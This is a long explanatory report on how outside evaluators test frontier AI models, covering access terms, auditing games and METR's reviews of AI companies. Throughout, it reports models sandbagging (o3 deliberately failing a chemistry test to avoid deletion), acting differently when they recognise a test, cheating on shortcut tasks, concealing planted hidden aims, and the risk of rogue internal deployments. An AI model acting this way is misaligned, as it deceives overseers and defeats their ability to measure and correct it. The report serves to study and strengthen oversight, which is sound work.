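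| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers, staff interview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Access through an interface, used for five tasks |

METR's ten business days in September 2026 were an improvement on February 2025, when it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had seven days with GPT-4.5. Testing time has therefore not declined steadily. The shortest period in miclchen's collection is AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

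Accounts of the same test can also differ. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, while METR gave the figure as three weeks. The 15 days may be working days, which would amount to three weeks.

An evaluator with more days of access may still depend just as much on the developer. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by its own tests. It stated that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment. A reader who knows only that METR tested Opus 5.5 before release could easily assume it had done both.

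A few weeks of access is not enough to answer some questions unless evaluators already have suitable tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said that it would need more hard tasks to do so. Writing good tasks and timing people on them is slow, so evaluators have to do it before the developer gives them access.

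A longer gap between the test and the release creates a different problem, because the developer can change the model in the meantime. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September. METR called the same snapshot "Model 3 Early" in its more detailed study. If Anthropic kept training the model in those seven weeks, some of the observations may not apply to the released version.

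### When a model recognises the test

Even a long test of the right model can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model may deliberately do badly in a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of how it tends to behave, it may act more cooperatively than it would in use.

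O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The result shows that sandbagging can occur, but because the incentive was so strong, it can't show how common sandbagging is in ordinary evaluations.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The card acknowledges that the lower figure might mean that the new model recognises tests less often, or that it recognises them as often but mentions it less. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, and the model's accuracy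 didn't fall in a test that gave it a reason to answer wrongly.

A model can recognise tests far more often than it mentions them. O'Brien cites AISI's finding that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said it thought it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Someone counting only the disclosures would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested, although it was better at identifying evaluations.

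AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage, and the model showed awareness of the evaluation in 3.2% of those samples. It showed such awareness in 9% of samples in a second test, in which sabotage was already under way when the model took over. Even these low rates limit confidence that the model would behave as well in real use. If a model suspected a test in nearly every sample, hardly any of the results would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

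A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, though models that behaved well only for evaluators would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose had opposite effects.

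In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test could look more or less dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't simply correct their results in one direction.

A small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a newer model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. The work took a few days and tested one obvious hint, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, it is a reason not to assume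 that a model that cheats less in tests also cheats less in use.

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find evaluation awareness that it doesn't put into words. Anthropic does this for its own models. cheema (2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter both spoken and unspoken awareness, and that without deeper access, rigorous claims about loss of control may soon be hard to verify.

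Another approach is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model and has the new one write the last reply. It found very little reasoning about graders or monitoring in these replies, but far more in some of its conventional tests. Outside evaluators can't easily copy the method, because the conversations belong to OpenAI's users and are stored on OpenAI's servers.

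### The case for short, confidential tests

OpenAI defends its non-disclosure agreements on the grounds that they let it show evaluators unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal results that it would not publish. It says it reviews evaluators' reports to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. It also offers to pay every evaluator, whatever the findings, though some decline. METR accepts much of this. It called reviews for sensitive information very reasonable and thought it useful to try out the practical steps of outside testing without the added difficulty of formal oversight.

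OpenAI's post doesn't defend short testing periods as such, but the best argument for them is probably that developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. Evaluators can't test the final version for long unless the developer delays the release, which is expensive when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. OpenAI does argue that outside evaluators needn't always run the tests themselves. For an open-weight model in 2025, it asked them to review its methods and results instead, because repeating the experiments would have required infrastructure that few organisations outside the largest AI companies have. The review led OpenAI to change its procedure, but reviewers still have to trust that the company ran the experiments as it described.

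Evaluators reply that their testing conditions are often worse than confidentiality or the release schedule requires. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some reported getting days for testing when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, and may reach the cap before they finish a thorough test. A developer could raise the cap without revealing more secrets or delaying the release.

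Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This gives evaluators a reason to be tactful even when the developer doesn't ask for any changes.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, questioned whether testing should wait until release, arguing that a capable model with bad aims could do harm earlier, during training or the developer's internal tests. Testing during training would also ease the rush before a launch. But evaluators would be testing unfinished models, so someone would have to check that their findings still held for the released version.

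## Withheld weights: what auditors find with and without them

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its weights. Nobody can say what it would have found with them, because the model's hidden faults, if any, are unknown. To measure the effect of access, researchers plant a fault in a model, challenge auditors to find it, and compare the results at different levels of access.

### Four teams and a planted aim

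*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these exercises, which are called auditing games. The researchers gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of exploiting mistakes made by reward models, programs often used in chatbot training to score answers roughly as human raters would.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes its training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also acted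 on the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tricked the model in conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of components that often match a recognisable concept.

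Four teams are too few to prove much. If one team was bound to fail whatever its access, perhaps because it was the least skilled, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the losing team had neither.

### Training data did most of the work

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools (for reading a model's internals) found the same hidden aim in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agents would do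 on other games, since Anthropic used this one to develop them.

Data search and interpretability were both key to winning, but the interpretability tools also depended on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fake Oxford documents and failed with one trained on other text. They suspect the tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

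In the researchers' own experiments, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool called a natural language autoencoder to see whether an auditor could manage without the training data. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction earn a higher score in training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool and no training data found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability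 tools.

The weights can reveal something that conversation doesn't, but about six in seven of those audits still failed. The original game was also unusually easy for auditors who had the data, because the documents described the fault. Anthropic points out that the data behind a real fault might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

### Models that underperform on purpose

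The UK's AISI ran a harder game that included harmless models, to catch auditors who suspect everything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, it performed at full ability. The team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

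The auditors had all five models' weights throughout. In the first phase they weren't allowed to train the models, but they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Relying on the probes would have given somewhat better predictions, but the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them.

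In the second phase the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors now classified two of the five models correctly. One of the two was a harmless model to which they gave a 49% probability of sandbagging, just within the 50% limit for clearing it. They had correctly identified Oak as sandbagging in the first phase, but now reversed that judgment. Later analysis indicated that training Oak on the hacking challenges would have exposed it, but the auditors had run out of time to train any model on them.

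Training was better at undoing sandbagging than at detecting it. One correct demonstration of the relevant task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it and test it again without deciding whether it was sandbagging. At least on this evidence, permission to fine-tune is more useful for this purpose than permission to read activations. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform of their own accord, and that they tested too few models to estimate detection rates.

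### When black-box tools did better

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested enough models in *AuditBench* to compare methods. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

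| Tools added to ordinary chat | Extra access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
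| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer. The helper is a second AI model that generates many varied prompts. Steering changes the model's activations while it answers.

The benefit of the white-box tools depended on how the target had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

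Extra access can make an auditor worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. It also neglected useful tools, and never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor might get more out of the same activations.

The results don't show that weights are useless to auditors, since anyone who has them can also use all the black-box tools. The three best "black-box" tools here need more control than a normal chat window gives, so a company could offer chat access to its model and still prevent auditors from using them.

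Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Prefilling and similar black-box methods extracted the secret more than 90% of the time in two settings. White-box methods beat simple questioning but were less successful than these black-box methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models with planted medical biases. All three white-box methods helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made auditors worse at finding age bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that tended to mention their bias, so they may miss bias in models that don't mention it.

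An auditor's background knowledge can also affect what they find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a secret loyalty to a particular party. Black-box audits missed the loyalty at three increasing levels of background knowledge. Detection rose modestly at a fourth, when the auditors knew whom the model served. Auditors can hardly expect to be told this, but a company's records might contain a clue.

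### What a clean audit can show

In these games the correct answer is known, but in a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find. A clean result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the auditors missed it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an aim during testing can leave exactly the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it. If so, the record can't support a claim that the aim is absent, and some laws and policies now require such claims.

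Bayes' rule shows how far this argument goes:

odds of a hidden aim after a clean audit = odds before × (chance that a model with the aim passes ÷ chance that a model without it passes)

If models with a hidden aim always pass an audit, and so do models without one, a pass is not evidence either way, however many conversations the auditor runs. If models with a hidden aim sometimes fail, a pass makes a hidden aim less likely. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that models without one always pass. If the audit method catches 58% of hidden aims, like the best one in AuditBench, a pass lowers that chance to about 2.2%. If the method catches 22%, the average on AuditBench's hardest group, a pass lowers it only to about 3.9%.

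So the argument is conclusive only for a model that hides perfectly. For less careful models, an audit's value depends on its detection rate, which can be high when the model isn't hiding at all. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an AI agent identified all three models trained for sabotage and cleared both harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the audit would catch current Claude models if they were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic, which is a narrower claim than saying the models have no such aim.

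However, all these detection rates come from faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that a tool's success on planted faults may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. An auditor who does the calculation above for an aim that arose naturally therefore has to guess the detection rate.

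### Whether internal evidence closes the gap

A model that hides an aim presumably still represents it somewhere, so auditors should examine its internals. There is good evidence that this can work. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a large audit, since 10,000 honest answers would produce about 100 alarms, but auditors who see only outputs may get no signal at all.

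Seth and Sankarapu also cite the hidden-objective game as a success for interpretability tools. That gives the tools too much credit, because the losing team also had no training data. Overall, though, they think internal evidence is necessary for claims about hidden aims but not yet reliable enough to settle them. One reason it is unreliable is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron can help represent many unrelated concepts.

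An auditor with access to a model's internals and the right tool can still miss the model's aim by examining the wrong layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the natural language autoencoder on activations from just before the middle of the model, its descriptions mentioned reward models and sometimes even the fake Oxford study. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions still mentioned specific biases but no longer mentioned reward models. The tool also invents details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

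Interpretability tools don't always add much to what an auditor can learn from reading a transcript. Anthropic had AI predictors use different tools to judge what was driving a model's behaviour. None of these predictors outperformed one that had only the transcript.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) nevertheless makes a strong case for deeper access. It describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to remove thoughts about being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another test, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

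Apollo Research wants evaluators to get raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff steer a model so that it stops suspecting a test, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as internal testers unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This last proposal seems the most useful, because nobody has to know in advance which tool will work best.

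Apollo Research also says that training suppresses signals in the activations less easily than it suppresses outputs. AuditBench offers little support for this, since the white-box tools lost their advantage on models trained harder not to confess. But that training didn't target the activations, and the tools may have been too crude. Internal access makes it harder for a model to hide an aim, but a scan that finds nothing is good evidence only if the tool would have detected the aim.

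### gpt-oss and what public weights reveal

Some developers remove the access problem by publishing the weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Outsiders can read the models' activations, write the start of their answers and fine-tune away their refusals. Two laboratories can also confirm they have the same model by comparing files.

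Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold for severe risk. Outside evaluators, including METR, reviewed this testing but did not repeat it.

Because the weights are public, an outside laboratory could refute that conclusion by training gpt-oss past the threshold. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence for the conclusion, but outsiders can keep trying for years with better methods, which they couldn't do in a two-week test before a release.

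A release like this one gives outsiders full white-box access but withholds evidence that might explain what they find. OpenAI published neither the training data nor the dangerous version it had made, so outsiders can't rerun its tests on the same model. In the hidden-objective game, access to training data had helped auditors the most. The weights also don't show how many training runs OpenAI tried or whether it reported all of them.

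### The risk of theft and misuse

Developers have a serious reason not to publish or lend weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its development, and can remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with funding from Google. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it makes the harm considerably easier, and low if it contributes only a little. These are some of their ratings:

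| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| See its training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

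Even black-box access is rated a high risk for bypassing safeguards. It is rated a medium risk for theft, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. Withholding the weights therefore doesn't remove the risk of misuse, and paying customers already pose much of it.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. Fine-tuning, the most useful method in AISI's sandbagging game, requires this access. But the danger of tampering is much smaller if the evaluator changes only a temporary copy that the developer deletes afterwards. Training data, which helped most in the hidden-objective game, could help a competitor rebuild the model.

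The ratings are judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents in the report didn't involve evaluators. In one, prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets. Such cases show that people want to steal AI technology, but not how often evaluators leak it.

The proposed safeguards include fine-tuning in a sealed-off environment, security screening for evaluators, logs of every session, and passwords that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. The safeguards proposed for access to weights include secure enclaves and environments that block exports. Such environments would have guarded directly against a leak like LLaMA's, because the researchers would never have had a copy to pass on.

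### Testing weights without holding them

The simplest arrangement is a supervised interface. The evaluator might ask the developer's system to train the model on 16 examples and run a certain test, or to return the activations for a list of prompts. The system checks that the request follows the agreed rules, runs it on a copy of the model, records it and sends back the results.

This works for models of any size, since the developer uses its own computers. In 2024 OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-4o to ordinary customers in a similar way. Most of the work is in building the interface and reviewing unusual requests. The method is not completely secure, because researchers have stolen part of a production language model through its interface, as Hurel and colleagues note. It also can't prove which model ran, so the evaluator has to trust the developer about that.

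A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. An audit in an enclave could work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement of the fingerprint with a secret key from its manufacturer.
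3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, which only the enclave can unlock.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The signed statement is evidence that this program ran on a genuine chip. If the program also calculates a fingerprint of the weights, the evaluator can later check whether another system uses the same weights. The evaluator's questions also stay secret, which would have avoided the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. But customers might still get a different model unless the public service provides a matching fingerprint.

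Enclaves slow a model only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chip, using models of up to 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The weak point is the hardware. In October 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from Intel chips by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to a server's memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. Someone with such a key can forge the signed statement, so it matters who has physical control of the machine.

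A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and it doesn't rely on trusted hardware. For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The evaluator sends a prompt, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer. The developer then expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy them. The evaluator can check the proof quickly on an ordinary computer.

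The proof shows that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, but it can't show that the answer reflects the model's full ability. If a model deliberately underperformed, its wrong answer would come with an equally valid proof.

The proofs are also slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth the size of AuditBench's targets. At that rate, proving 300 answers one after another would take about three days.

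An evaluator could save time by collecting all the answers first, then choosing a random sample for the developer to prove. If another model had written 10% of the answers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. At zkLLM's speed, those 20 proofs would take about five hours.

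## METR's review of internal models at four AI companies

AI companies' staff use new models for coding and research before customers can buy them. A test before release, like METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, comes too late to prevent harm from this earlier use, which can occur even if the model is never sold. METR's *Updates* page lists a January 2025 post on why pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

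From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a code editor. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving.

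### Assessing a company instead of a product

METR calls this exercise "entity-based" because it assessed companies, not particular models. Evaluators who test a model want to know what it can do and how it tends to behave. When they assess a company, they also want to know which other models it has, what its staff allow those models to do, and whether anyone would notice if one of them did something it wasn't allowed to do.

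A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has permission to change the company's software, so this kind of assessment requires a lot of information beyond the model itself, such as what the company permits it to do. The assessment can also cover models the company never releases to the public, but the evaluator still has to trust the company about which of its internal models is the most capable.

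METR intends to repeat the review periodically instead of tying it to model releases. This avoids the rush before a launch, but companies can then launch models without waiting for the result.

METR was concerned with "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped its evidence under means (what harm the companies' internal agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

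The first half of that conclusion is about what could have happened, not what METR observed. The second half may not have stayed true for long, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### What the companies' terms do to the conclusions

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the overall conclusion is METR's own. The companies had more control over the evidence and over whether they appeared in the report.

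Any participant could leave silently until it approved the release of some of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that step, so a company could read its own assessment before deciding whether to stay. Like a veto, this option weakens conclusions about AI companies in general, though not the conclusion about the four named companies, because companies with worse results may have left unnoticed.

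Each company could also redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Redactions make it harder for readers to judge how well the evidence supports each finding. Anonymisation weakens conclusions about individual companies, since a finding could be about any of the four.

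METR admits that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers therefore can't infer much from the absence of criticism, since METR may have found a fault and left it out to avoid a dispute. The omissions should affect the main conclusion less, because METR says it left out only side issues, although METR itself decided which issues those were.

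METR depends on AI companies for access to their internal models, not for fees, as a financial auditor does. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, so no AI company can threaten its income by cancelling a contract. But a company can decline to take part next time, and METR would then have no way to see its internal models.

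### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes its own risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In these reviews METR mainly checks whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions, so METR can work with documents and interviews and doesn't need to run many tests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw unredacted versions of the report and of a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, as well as sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also saw the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's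 danger thresholds.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment was likely to depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every special tool or setting needed to bring out the model's full performance. Most of the ten assumptions are claims about the company's conduct. METR can't publish Anthropic's answers.

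To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and to contact those employees privately. If a company gave false answers, its employees might then contradict them. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's answers. The method is promising, but one interview can't confirm much.

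METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and evaluators learn less from reading it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but the exchange shows that evaluators may need to follow up on a company's answers to find mistakes.

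METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss any misaligned reasoning that Opus 4 never put into words, though METR considered such reasoning unlikely in a model with so few abilities. METR also thought Anthropic's success at finding planted faults, including the secret aim in the hidden-objective game, was weak evidence that it would catch a subtler one, because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger.

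Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR judged them reasonable on balance. It said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment covered the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and the increase in computing power used to train Opus 4. METR saw the redacted estimates of computing power but couldn't directly verify them.

METR published its second review, of Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It again received the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

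METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff have used. Reviewers of an internal model would have to rely more on the parts of the argument that METR found weak.

In May 2026 METR published the harshest of the three reviews, on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that this model and the company's less capable ones posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated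 answers to such questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

The section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A report with no redactions can therefore withhold more than one with several, if it summarises evidence instead of publishing it.

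METR also changed how it showed the effect of its comments. In 2025, an early draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After METR and the company revised their documents, the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR disclosed those totals, but readers saw only its detailed comments on the improved report. For both 2026 reports, METR published one review of the original version and another of the revised version, and advised readers to use the first. This is better because it shows how well the company argued its case before an expert helped to fix it.

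### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

In the May review, METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before it could do all of it, which could also be dangerous. METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. During that investigation, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the METR team's access as "employee-like".

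According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes figures on both main stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results.

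METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Much of the published support for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The calculation compares how steeply the index rose in two periods:

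acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean that the past year brought nearly two years of progress on the index at the old pace. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

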